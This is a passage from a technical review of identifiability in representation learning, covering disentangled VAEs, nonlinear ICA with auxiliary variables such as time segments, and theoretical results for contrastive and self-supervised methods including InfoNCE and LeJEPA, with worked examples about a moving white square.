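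Locatello and colleagues compared six variants. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a constant β, and AnnealedVAE gradually allows more information through during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the latent coordinates, while two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the coordinates towards the identity. The researchers trained every variant at six strengths, with 50 random seeds for each, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same small convolutional network with ten latent coordinates.

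The datasets consisted of simple, mostly synthetic images with known and independent factors. One, dSprites, contains white shapes on a black background that vary in features such as position and size. Three others modified dSprites by adding random colours, background noise or patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. These conditions favour methods that assume independent factors.

No variant was consistently the best. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in the models' disentanglement scores on average. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates should barely affect such scores, so runs that differed only in their seed must have kept different information or divided it differently among the coordinates. In the terms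 of Nelson and colleagues, this is a practical failure of statistical identifiability up to order and scale. The theorem alone does not predict this failure, since a strong but mistaken bias would have made all the runs agree.

With so much variation between runs, a user without labels would need some way to recognise the good ones. Locatello and colleagues found none. The reconstruction error, the penalty, the overall training objective and the estimated dependence between coordinates showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Another idea was to find good settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. The researchers picked the best setting according to one seed, trained with it under another seed, and checked how often the result equalled or beat a randomly chosen model:

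| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Picking at random would score about 50%, so a setting that worked well on one dataset was only slightly better than a random setting on another dataset. Even with a good setting, the user still doesn't know which seeds went well.

The penalties did not always have their intended effect either. Most variants made the coordinates of the random points in the clouds less dependent on one another. But researchers normally use the mean of each cloud as the representation, and the coordinates of the means generally became more dependent as the regularisation increased. The exception was a version of DIP-VAE that constrains the means directly.

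A common argument for disentanglement is that it should let models trained on the representation learn from fewer labels. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, then dividing their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on dSprites and its modifications, but the scores may partly reflect how much information a representation contains. The researchers also caution that their models were not reliably disentangled, so this was a weak test of what good disentanglement could do.

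*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covered more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. It found that the disentanglement metrics differ systematically, and concluded only that more disentanglement does not *necessarily* reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. The team noted in a commentary that, by then, newer studies, several by its own members, had found disentangled representations useful for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning. The negative finding about usefulness has therefore held up less well than the one about choosing models without labels, although all of this evidence comes from small networks and toy images.

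### Why variational autoencoders often find the right axes

Trained VAEs often have coordinates that each follow a single factor, even though their design gives little reason to expect it. Their prior is a standard normal, so they face the old problem of factor rotation as well as the nonlinear one. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that rotating the latent space leaves the idealised objective unchanged if the decoder reverses the rotation.

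Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to a simplification that engineers probably adopted for convenience. The clouds in a standard VAE have a diagonal covariance matrix, so the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. The clouds can be stretched along the axes but not diagonally, so rotating the latent space can change the training loss.

They illustrate the effect with a linear decoder that turns two latent variables into three outputs:

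(z₁, z₂) ↦ (4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂)

Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² in the two coordinates adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the expected squared error, where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The penalty discourages precision and in effect fixes the product σ₁σ₂. If that product is 1, the lowest possible added error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, with much less noise in z₁ than in z₂. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, the decoder reconstructs equally well from noiseless latents, but the added error becomes 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², whose minimum is 52.4, more than twice as high. The first arrangement has a lower minimum because one coordinate matters much more than the other, so the encoder can encode the less important one less precisely. The best rotation reduces the added error to about 23.2 and makes the two columns of the decoder's matrix exactly orthogonal.

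The general theorem, which covers nonlinear decoders, assumes that each latent coordinate is either almost noiseless or ignored by the decoder. This held for over 90% of training time in the researchers' experiments. Under this assumption, and with the rest of the loss held fixed, the error due to noise is smallest when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, are orthogonal at every data point. Small changes to different latent coordinates then change the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes data by perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they explain, so a VAE behaves locally somewhat like PCA.

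To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix, which restores the freedom to rotate. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard version and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder, which has no noise and no preferred axes. On a synthetic dataset with linear mixing, the standard version scored 0.99 and the full-covariance version 0.71. According to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), a full-covariance model has infinitely many solutions, while a diagonal model must find one of a finite subset of them. The experiments support the proposed mechanism, but with a score of 0.33 out of 1, the standard version was still far from solving the problem on dSprites.

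The white square is an example where this bias helps. Moving the square to the right darkens pixels at its left edge and brightens pixels at its right edge, while enlarging it brightens pixels on all four sides. In the inner product of these two changes, the contributions of the left and right edges cancel, so position and size act in perpendicular directions. The left and right edges are worse coordinates, because moving either one alone also changes the square's height, and their effects overlap at the top and bottom. A VAE should therefore favour position and size. If the square is replaced by a bar of fixed height, the left and right edges affect separate pixels, so they also act in perpendicular directions. Shifting the bar then changes the image as much as increasing its half-width by the same amount. If position and half-width have equal variance, the bias favours neither that pair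 of coordinates nor the two edges.

Others use the same idea as an assumption about how the data are generated. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that factors with perpendicular effects are identifiable up to order and componentwise functions, even if they are dependent, provided that all combinations of their values can occur and some technical conditions hold. This result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the assumption excludes most mixing functions, including the f ∘ T⁻¹ that the theorem depends on. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present it as a challenge to the impossibility claims.

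The bias also suggested a way to choose models without labels. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) builds on the explanation by Rolínek and colleagues. Moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size differ in how much they matter for reconstruction, and this difference gives each dataset its own preferred axes. Successful runs should then resemble one another. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues describe the resulting method as a heuristic based on stability. It can find runs that agree, but their shared axes are the true factors only if the variance in the images lines up with those factors.

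Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much disentanglement depends on that alignment. They slightly altered every image in dSprites and in Shapes3D, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes. The changes kept all the true factors intact but added a little variance in directions that mixed them. Disentanglement dropped drastically for the leading VAE methods. Their earlier success had therefore depended on a property of the benchmarks, and a small change to the data made the same bias hinder recovery of the true factors. One other method, a form of nonlinear ICA that uses dependence over time, performed as well as before.

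## Auxiliary variables and time as sources of identifiability

Darmois's construction made the left edge of the white square, a, independent of the ratio v, but only for one distribution of position and size. Suppose that in a second stretch of video the positions vary as before but the sizes cover only the middle half of their old range. When a = 0, v now lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and when a = 1/2, it lies between 0 and 1. Since a and v are now dependent, a learner that requires independence in both stretches can reject this pair. Position and size are independent in both stretches, so they meet this requirement.

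The stretch of video is an example of an auxiliary variable u, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables but not the mixing function. The latent variables must be independent once u is known:

log p(z | u) = log p₁(z₁ | u) + … + log pₙ(zₙ | u)

Sources that are independent given the auxiliary variable u may still be correlated overall. For example, two sources that are both larger or both more variable in the evening can be dependent over the whole day but independent at any given hour. Besides a time segment, u could be a class label, the subject in a medical study or the country in an international study. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that each new segment adds its own independence constraints on the same unknown function, so the number of constraints is roughly multiplied by the number of segments.

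### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method:

1. Cut a time series into segments and label each observation with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the label from a single observation. The last hidden layer outputs n features h(x), and a linear classifier turns them into a score for each segment.
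3. Discard the classifier and keep the features.

The labels have no interest in themselves, but predicting them as well as possible requires knowing how the distribution of observations differs between segments. With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the optimal score for segment τ, relative to segment 1, is a log ratio of densities:

w_τ·h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x)

In the simplest model of the sources, the log density of zᵢ in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) minus a normalising constant. With q(z) = −z²/2, for example, the source is Gaussian and λᵢ(τ) is one divided by its variance. The density of the observations is then

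log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(τ)

where z = f⁻¹(x) and J is the Jacobian of f⁻¹. The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. It depends on the unknown mixing function but not on the segment, so subtracting the density for segment 1 removes it:

Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) = w_τ·h(x) + constant

There is one such equation for each segment. If the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) has rank n, solving the equations gives every q(zᵢ) as a linear combination of the features plus a constant. The network has then undone the nonlinear part of the mixing. If the sources are also independent over the whole recording, linear ICA can separate the q(zᵢ), because q is bounded above, so q(zᵢ) cannot be Gaussian.

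For Gaussian sources, this procedure returns squares, which lose the sign of each source. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs are also recoverable, because the surface where zᵢ = 0 divides the observations into two halves, but warn that recovering them may be very difficult in practice.

They tested the method on 20 artificial sources mixed by networks of different depths. It recovered the absolute values of the sources reasonably well, while an autoencoder and two older ICA methods failed once the mixing was nonlinear. More segments improved recovery, and deeper mixing networks made it worse. They also trained the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A linear classifier used the learned features to tell whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting, and it was more accurate than with features from the other methods.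 This suggests that the features are useful, but it can't confirm that they are the true sources, because the true sources are unknown.

### The theorem behind the identifiable variational autoencoder

Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended the argument in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They allow noise, x = f(z) + ε, and fewer latent variables than observed ones. The mixing function f must be injective, and each latent variable must have a distribution from an exponential family, given u:

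p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

Each latent variable has k fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, its sufficient statistics, and u changes only their weights λᵢⱼ(u). The function Qᵢ is also fixed, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both depend on u has k = 2, with statistics z and z².

Suppose that two models give the same distribution of observations for every u. If the Fourier transform of the noise distribution is almost never zero, we can divide it out, and the distributions must also match without noise. Now take the log densities at a reference value u₀ and subtract them from those at u₁, …, u_nk. Everything that depends only on x cancels within each model, including the Jacobian and the Qᵢ. With hats for the second model, this leaves

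LᵀT(z) = L̂ᵀT̂(ẑ) + b

The vector T(z) contains all nk statistics, b is constant, and column l of the nk × nk matrix L is λ(u_l) − λ(u₀). If L is invertible, then

T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c, where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̂ᵀ

The rest of the proof shows that A is invertible, provided that the statistics of each latent variable are differentiable and not redundant.

The variability condition requires that some nk + 1 values of u make L invertible. Ten Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances change with u therefore need at least 21 values. Having 21 values is not sufficient by itself, because L would be zero if the latent variables had the same distribution at every value.

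A could still mix the statistics of different latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues rule this out, under some smoothness conditions, when k is at least 2, or when k = 1 and the statistic is not monotonic, as with z². The latent variables are then identifiable up to order and componentwise functions, even if they are not independent over the whole recording.

The main exception is a Gaussian whose mean changes but whose variance does not. If position and size have equal, constant variances and only their means change between segments, the left and right edges are also independent Gaussians with changing means, so both pairs fit the data equally well. With enough variation in the means, however, the ambiguity is only linear, whereas without u there are arbitrary nonlinear alternatives.

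Khemakhem and colleagues fitted the model with a VAE whose prior depends on u, which they called the identifiable VAE. On five artificial sources with 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, it reached an MCC above 0.95, while three VAE variants that ignored u did poorly. In another test, the mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone almost revealed the segment. The time-contrastive network classified observations accurately but did not separate the sources, whereas the identifiable VAE separated them. The guarantee for time-contrastive learning applies to an exactly optimal classifier, which would have had to learn the full density ratios, but not to a merely good one.

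### Two sources whose variances change

Let the position z₁ and size z₂ of the white square, each measured from its mean, be Gaussian with variances that change between segments. Here n = 2 and k = 1, so the theorem requires three segments.

| Segment | Variance of position | Variance of size | 1/variance of position | 1/variance of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
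| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |

Let D₁(x) be the log density of an image in segment 0 minus its log density in segment 1, and let D₂(x) be the same for segment 2. A learner can estimate both without knowing f. Since a Gaussian log density contains the term −z²/(2σ²), we have, apart from constants,

D₁ = ½z₁² + z₂² and D₂ = z₁² + ½z₂²

Solving these gives z₁² = ⅔(2D₂ − D₁) and z₂² = ⅔(2D₁ − D₂).

The learner doesn't know the variances, so it can't calculate these weights directly. So far, another model that fits equally well could have a latent variable ẑ₁ with ẑ₁² = αz₁² + βz₂² + c. But neither α nor β can be negative, or the right side would be negative for some images. If both were positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at z₁ = z₂ = 0, whereas the left side reaches its minimum wherever ẑ₁ = 0, which is a whole curve of images. One of the weights must therefore be zero, and ẑ₁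 is either position or size, up to scale and sign.

If the two variances change in proportion, from (1, 1) to (4, 4) and then to (9, 9), every log density ratio is a multiple of z₁² + z₂² plus a constant. L therefore has rank 1, and more segments of this kind would not raise the rank. The learner can find how far each square is from the average square, but not in which direction. As with linear mixtures, rotating the latent space leaves the distribution in every segment unchanged. So does a swirl that rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Because the swirl is nonlinear, the latents are not even linearly identifiable. The same is true of variances in any other fixed ratio, since rescaling the latents makes the variances equal.

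For linear mixtures, two segments with different variance ratios were enough to separate the sources. With an arbitrary mixing function, segments 0 and 1 of the table would not be enough, because D₁ is constant along ellipses and a suitable swirl along those ellipses preserves both distributions. Linear mixing rules out such swirls.

### Using the past as the auxiliary variable

In a stationary series, the distribution is the same in every segment, so time-contrastive learning cannot tell the segments apart. But each source's past may still predict its present. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) introduced permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations, (x(t), x(t − 1)), from pairs whose second member comes from a random time. The previous observation serves as the auxiliary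 variable u. Time again adds constraints, because each source must be independent of the others' past as well as their present.

An older method by Sprekeler and colleagues could separate nonlinear mixtures only if every source had a different autocorrelation. Permutation-contrastive learning also works when all the sources have the same distribution, if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The past of a Gaussian series affects the mean of its next value but not the variance, so the exception above applies. Gaussian sources with identical autocorrelations therefore remain inseparable, as they are in linear mixtures.

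The original proof also requires "uniform dependence", which is stronger than ordinary dependence. Moniri's slides on *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* define it to mean that the mixed second derivative of the log density of two consecutive values is never zero. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) weakens the conditions to cover more processes and corrects the definition of the Gaussian-like exception.

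Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, brought the two methods into one framework. The classifier receives an observation together with either its own u or one shuffled from elsewhere in the dataset. Its optimal score is log p(x | u) − log p(x), in which the Jacobian cancels as before. They restrict the score to a sum Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), so that each feature interacts with u separately. Any auxiliary variable that meets the conditions will do, including time and the past together. (Related views of the same object can also supply information, but they require separate theorems.)

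Instead of an exponential family, this version requires that at every point z there are 2n + 1 values of u for which the first and second derivatives of the log densities log pᵢ(zᵢ | u) change in 2n linearly independent ways. If the feature extractor is also invertible, its outputs are the sources up to order and componentwise functions, without linear ICA afterwards. Exponential families with k = 1 never satisfy this condition, because u can change their derivatives in only n independent ways. The example with changing variances therefore requires the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues.

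Two learners with different auxiliary variables u, such as time segments for one and subject labels for the other, both recover the same sources as long as each variable meets the conditions for those sources.

### What the data can reveal about the assumptions

It is easy to choose a u that breaks conditional independence. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn against computing u from x. If u is the position of the square's right edge, for example, then position plus half-width equals u, so once u is known, position determines width and vice versa. A label such as "touches the right side of the frame" also makes them dependent, but less strongly. They add that if a u computed from x were enough to make the model identifiable, it would contradict Darmois's result, so u must bring in new information.

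Conditional independence is partly testable. In the model with one statistic per source, the log density ratio between any two segments must be a linear combination of the same n functions plus a constant, and data from more than n + 1 segments can violate this. One can also test whether the learned variables are independent within each segment. As in linear ICA, passing these tests shows that some set of variables meets the assumptions, but not that those variables are the true factors.

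The variability condition is easier to check. Khemakhem and colleagues note that if L is invertible, the matrix L̂ of any equally good model is invertible too, so a singular L̂ means the condition is violated. If the model is correct and fits exactly, an invertible L̂ also implies an invertible L, because the two models have symmetrical roles in the proof. Khemakhem and colleagues also show that weights drawn independently at random satisfy the condition almost surely, but real changes may not be independent. If drowsiness scaled the variance of every brain source by the same factor, L would have rank 1 no matter how long the recording was.

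With finite data, a matrix can be invertible but nearly useless. Suppose the values of 1/variance were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 2.01) in the three segments. Then z₂² equals 200(D₂ − D₁) plus a constant, so any error in D₂ − D₁ becomes 200 times larger in z₂². Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, suggest that the condition number, which measures how close a matrix is to singular, could help to bound the necessary sample size. They observe that identifiability conditions often give little practical guidance on how much variation is needed or how to produce it. One of the few finite-sample analyses is *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), which studies the shuffled-u method.

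The learner may not know u, for instance when nobody can say where one brain state ends and another begins. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) treats the segment as a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, which removes the need for manual segmentation but not the conditions on f. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. A continuous latent variable cannot map injectively to a finite set of values, so the discrete case needs a different argument, although their experiments suggest recovery may still be possible.

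### Exchangeable data and observed sources

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues explain the role of u through exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if nature first drew a hidden parameter θ and then drew each observation independently given θ:

p(x¹, …, x^N) = ∫ p(θ) ∏ᵢ p(xⁱ | θ) dθ

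In the video example, θ could be the variances of position and size in one segment. If θ never changes, the observations are independent draws from one distribution and Darmois's construction applies. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues prove that the variability condition of time-contrastive learning requires θ to change between segments. The components of θ must also change differently from one another, so variances that stay proportional to each other are not sufficient.

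The same account covers the direction of causation between two observed variables. If there are no hidden common causes, data from many environments can reveal the direction when either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism that produces the effect changes, even if the other stays fixed.

For latent variables, a change in the sources can likewise be equivalent to a change in the mixing function. If the variance of a Gaussian position rises from 1 to 4, the result is the same distribution of images as if the variance had stayed at 1 and a mechanism had doubled each displacement from the mean before f turned the position into pixels. The mixing function can therefore vary between segments in this limited way without affecting identifiability, but the data do not distinguish a change in the source from a change in the mechanism.

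Other changes to the mixing function are a problem because the Jacobian no longer cancels. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) encounter this in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, where they use a source itself as u. In images of a robot arm, for example, one joint's angle may be easy to measure, and holding it fixed can make the movements of the joints on either side independent. But the angle also affects the image, so changing u changes the function that maps the remaining sources to pixels. They therefore assume that the mixing function preserves volume. The absolute value of its Jacobian determinant is then 1 everywhere, so the logarithm of that value is zero without any subtraction.

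Kim and colleagues' theorem gives block identifiability up to the order of the blocks, and sources within a block may remain dependent given u. It also requires a known causal graph, which determines the sources to condition on. If two hidden sources have an observed common cause and an observed common effect, conditioning on the cause can separate them, but conditioning on the effect as well makes them dependent again. Kim and colleagues therefore search the subsets of observed sources for the one that divides the hidden sources into the most blocks. Conditioning on observed sources removes the need for an external label, but the theorem assumes volume preservation, a strong restriction because few real imaging processes are known to have this property.

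## Pairs of related observations: contrastive and self-supervised learning

Like time segments, labels and measured sources, a second view of the same scene can give the learner information beyond the observation itself, even if the view is unlabeled. If the white square's position and size are each measured on a scale from −1 to 1, then when a square of average size moves from position 0 to 0.5, its left edge a goes from 0 to 1/4 and Darmois's ratio v goes from 0 to 1/3. The move changes both a and v, but it changes position without changing size. The learner had no reason to prefer position and size as coordinates when it saw only single frames, but it does when it sees pairs of frames in which squares often move without growing.

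Self-supervised learning, which trains on tasks built from unlabelled data, uses such pairs on a large scale. A pair may be two video frames, two camera views, or a photograph and an altered copy of it. The alterations, called augmentations, include cropping, blurring and changing the colours. Each pair corresponds to two latent vectors, z and z̃, and the theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the distribution of z̃ given z.

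### The InfoNCE loss and latents on a sphere

Contrastive learning trains an encoder g to recognise which of several images is the partner x̃ of an image x. The other candidates, x₁⁻ to x_M⁻, are random images from the dataset, known as negatives. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

L = −E log [ exp(g(x)·g(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(g(x)·g(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(g(x)·g(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The outputs have length 1, so g(x)·g(x̃) is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in angle affects the loss.

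Roland Zimmermann and colleagues prove in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that minimising this loss can recover the latents up to a rotation. They assume that z is uniform on the unit sphere and that z̃ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z̃). This is roughly a Gaussian bump on the sphere, centred on z, and a larger κ makes it narrower. With h = g ∘ f, the argument has three steps:

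1. The best possible score for a candidate is log p(x̃ | x) − log p(x̃), plus a term that depends only on x. The Jacobian of f appears in both densities and cancels, as in time-contrastive learning.
2. Because z is uniform, log p(z̃) is constant, so h(z)·h(z̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ + c(z). Let τ = 1/κ. Setting z̃ = z makes both inner products 1, so c(z) = 0 and h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃.
3. The map h therefore preserves every angle. If e₁, …, e_d are the coordinate axes, the vectors h(eᵢ) are perpendicular, and the component of h(z) along h(eᵢ) is z·eᵢ = zᵢ. So h(z) = Σᵢ zᵢ h(eᵢ), which is an orthogonal linear map.

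The rotation cannot be determined because rotating the latents leaves both distributions unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues also cover pairs whose density depends on another distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Few linear maps preserve that distance, so the latents are identifiable up to order, sign and scale.

### Why crops do not fit the theorem

The von Mises–Fisher distribution spreads z̃ equally in every direction around z, so all latents must change to the same extent. Reizinger and colleagues point out that this rules out heavy crops, which are very important in practice. *InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how unevenly real augmentations change the latents. Cropping to a small patch drastically changes some latents and blurring moderately changes sharpness, but neither is supposed to change the kind of object in the image.

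They replace the assumption with

p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(−(z̃ − z)ᵀ Λ (z̃ − z))

where Λ is an unknown diagonal matrix and a large entry means that the augmentation barely changes that latent. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, learns an estimate of Λ together with the encoder. They prove that only latents with equal entries in Λ can still rotate among themselves. Unequal changes, which contradict the original theorem, thus become useful once the loss allows for them.

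On the photograph datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary contrastive training loses, but its representations were worse for classifying the images. According to Reizinger and colleagues, it also remains unexplained why trained encoders often leave out some latent dimensions, and why a layer before the last one often works better in later tasks. The theorems describe the last layer, where the loss is applied.

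### What an augmentation leaves unchanged

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume much less about the latents and prove a weaker form of recovery. They divide z into content, which the augmentation never changes, and style, every part of which it changes at least some of the time. The latents may depend on one another, and content may cause style. The encoder has one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, and minimises

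E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The entropy H measures how evenly the outputs spread over the unit cube, and reaches its maximum of 0 when they are uniform. InfoNCE with many negatives approximates this objective. Under mild conditions on f and the densities, every minimiser block-identifies the content, and its output does not depend on style.

In this example, images show coloured rectangles whose width w, height y and hue q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The augmentation resamples the hue and keeps the width and height fixed. The losses for five possible encoders are as follows.

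| Output | Mean squared difference | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (w, q) | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| (w, y²) | 0 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (w, w) | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Two independent uniform variables, each a mixture of w and y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Encoding the hue makes the paired outputs differ, and leaving out the height reduces the entropy. The last encoder rotates the factors through a Gaussian, as in the impossibility theorem, and does as well as the first. The augmentation therefore separates shape from colour but not width from height.

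The proof uses Darmois's construction to show that a loss of 0 is always possible. Applied to the content alone, the construction gives outputs that are uniform and identical for both views. Any other minimiser must therefore also have a loss of 0. If its output depended on style anywhere, some pairs would have different outputs and the first term of the loss would be positive. So the minimiser must be a function of content only, and von Kügelgen and colleagues use the uniformity of its outputs over the cube to show that this function is invertible.

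Since R² measures predictability, style can still have a high R² when it depends on content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, the R² for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when content caused style and the variables within each block also depended on one another.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares. When they changed the hues in the latent variables and re-rendered the scene, a linear classifier identified the object with a score of 1.00, and the representation contained nothing about the hue of the spotlight or the background. But the representation predicted the object's rotation, which also stayed the same, with an R² of only 0.30, so training did not recover the whole content block, although the theorem predicts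 that it should. When they instead distorted the colours of the finished images, as practitioners do, the score for the object's class fell to 0.42. Such distortions create colour combinations that the renderer could not produce, and the encoder can then match the two views by other features that survive the distortion. Adding small crops removed those shortcuts and raised the score to 1.00.

The choice of augmentations therefore determines which latent variables count as content. Models trained on the same photographs with different augmentations may keep different blocks of these variables.

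### Pairs that share an unknown set of factors

When different pairs leave different factors unchanged, the overlap between two shared blocks can isolate a single factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs in which exactly k of the d independent factors change. The learner knows k but not which factors changed. The factors are identifiable up to order and componentwise functions if the mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse and if every factor has some chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

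For the coloured rectangles with k = 1, some pairs share width and height, and others share width and hue. Only width belongs to both sets. If width and height always changed together, no overlap could separate them. (The counterfactual pairs studied in causal representation learning arise similarly, by intervening on a latent variable and keeping everything else the same.)

The value of k is rarely known for real pairs, so Locatello and colleagues built a variational autoencoder that estimates which factors each pair shares. It measures how much the encoder's distribution for each coordinate differs between the two images. If a coordinate's difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, the model treats that coordinate as shared and averages its two distributions, which forces both images to have the same value for it.

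The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs, including some trained with knowledge of which factors were shared, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The adaptive models were consistently more disentangled on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robotic arm, and they did best when few factors changed. The reconstruction loss on pairs also indicated which models would be useful in later tasks, so users could choose between models without labels, which the 2019 study of unsupervised methods had found no way to do. However, all the pairs came from datasets with known factors, and the researchers sampled them to match the assumed process. Pairs from ordinary video may not match it, because two frames may differ slightly in nearly every factor.

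### LeJEPA and Gaussian latents

Contrastive methods use negatives partly to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same output. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the representation of one view from that of another and need another way to prevent collapse. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, makes the outputs for each pair similar while a regulariser pushes the distribution of all outputs towards a standard Gaussian.

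With David Klindt, they prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* when this recovers the latents linearly. Their class of worlds has three properties:

- The latents are independent and change independently of one another.
- Both views have the same latent distribution.
- The new value of each latent is a function of its old value plus independent noise.

In the Gaussian case, z is standard normal and z̃ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is also standard normal and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Among all encoders whose outputs h(z) are standard normal,

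E‖h(z̃) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)d

and equality holds only if h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q.

Since every output has unit variance, making paired outputs similar is the same as making them correlated. Any output can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated functions of the latents of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between the views. With ρ = 0.9, for example, z₁ has correlation 0.9, but the quadratic function (z₁² − 1)/√2 has correlation 0.81. If degree k accounts for a share wₖ of an output's variance, the correlation of the whole output is

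w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

with equality only if w₁ = 1. Any nonlinearity therefore increases the loss. The best outputs are linear, and they can be uncorrelated with unit variance only if their matrix is orthogonal.

The theorem excludes the swirl that caused the learner to fail when all variances changed in proportion. A swirl preserves the Gaussian distribution, so the regulariser cannot detect it, but the swirl makes the two views less correlated. When Klindt and colleagues used a swirl as the mixing function, LeJEPA undid it up to a rotation.

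For non-Gaussian latents, no invertible linear map has a standard normal output. The converse theorem therefore requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated with unit variance. If every minimiser under that requirement is linear, then the latents must be Gaussian. The reason is that the learner prefers the functions of the latents that change most slowly between views. For small steps with constant noise, the slowest function φ of a latent with density p satisfies

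φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

for some positive constant λ. If φ is linear, say φ(z) = z − μ, then (log p)′ = −λ(z − μ), which is the equation of a Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function is still monotonic but no longer a straight line.

Klindt and colleagues point out that this reverses the role of the Gaussian in linear ICA, where it is the one distribution that prevents separation. The two results are compatible because they concern different ambiguities. Gaussian latents allow LeJEPA to remove all nonlinear distortion, but they leave the rotation undetermined, as it was for psychologists using factor analysis.

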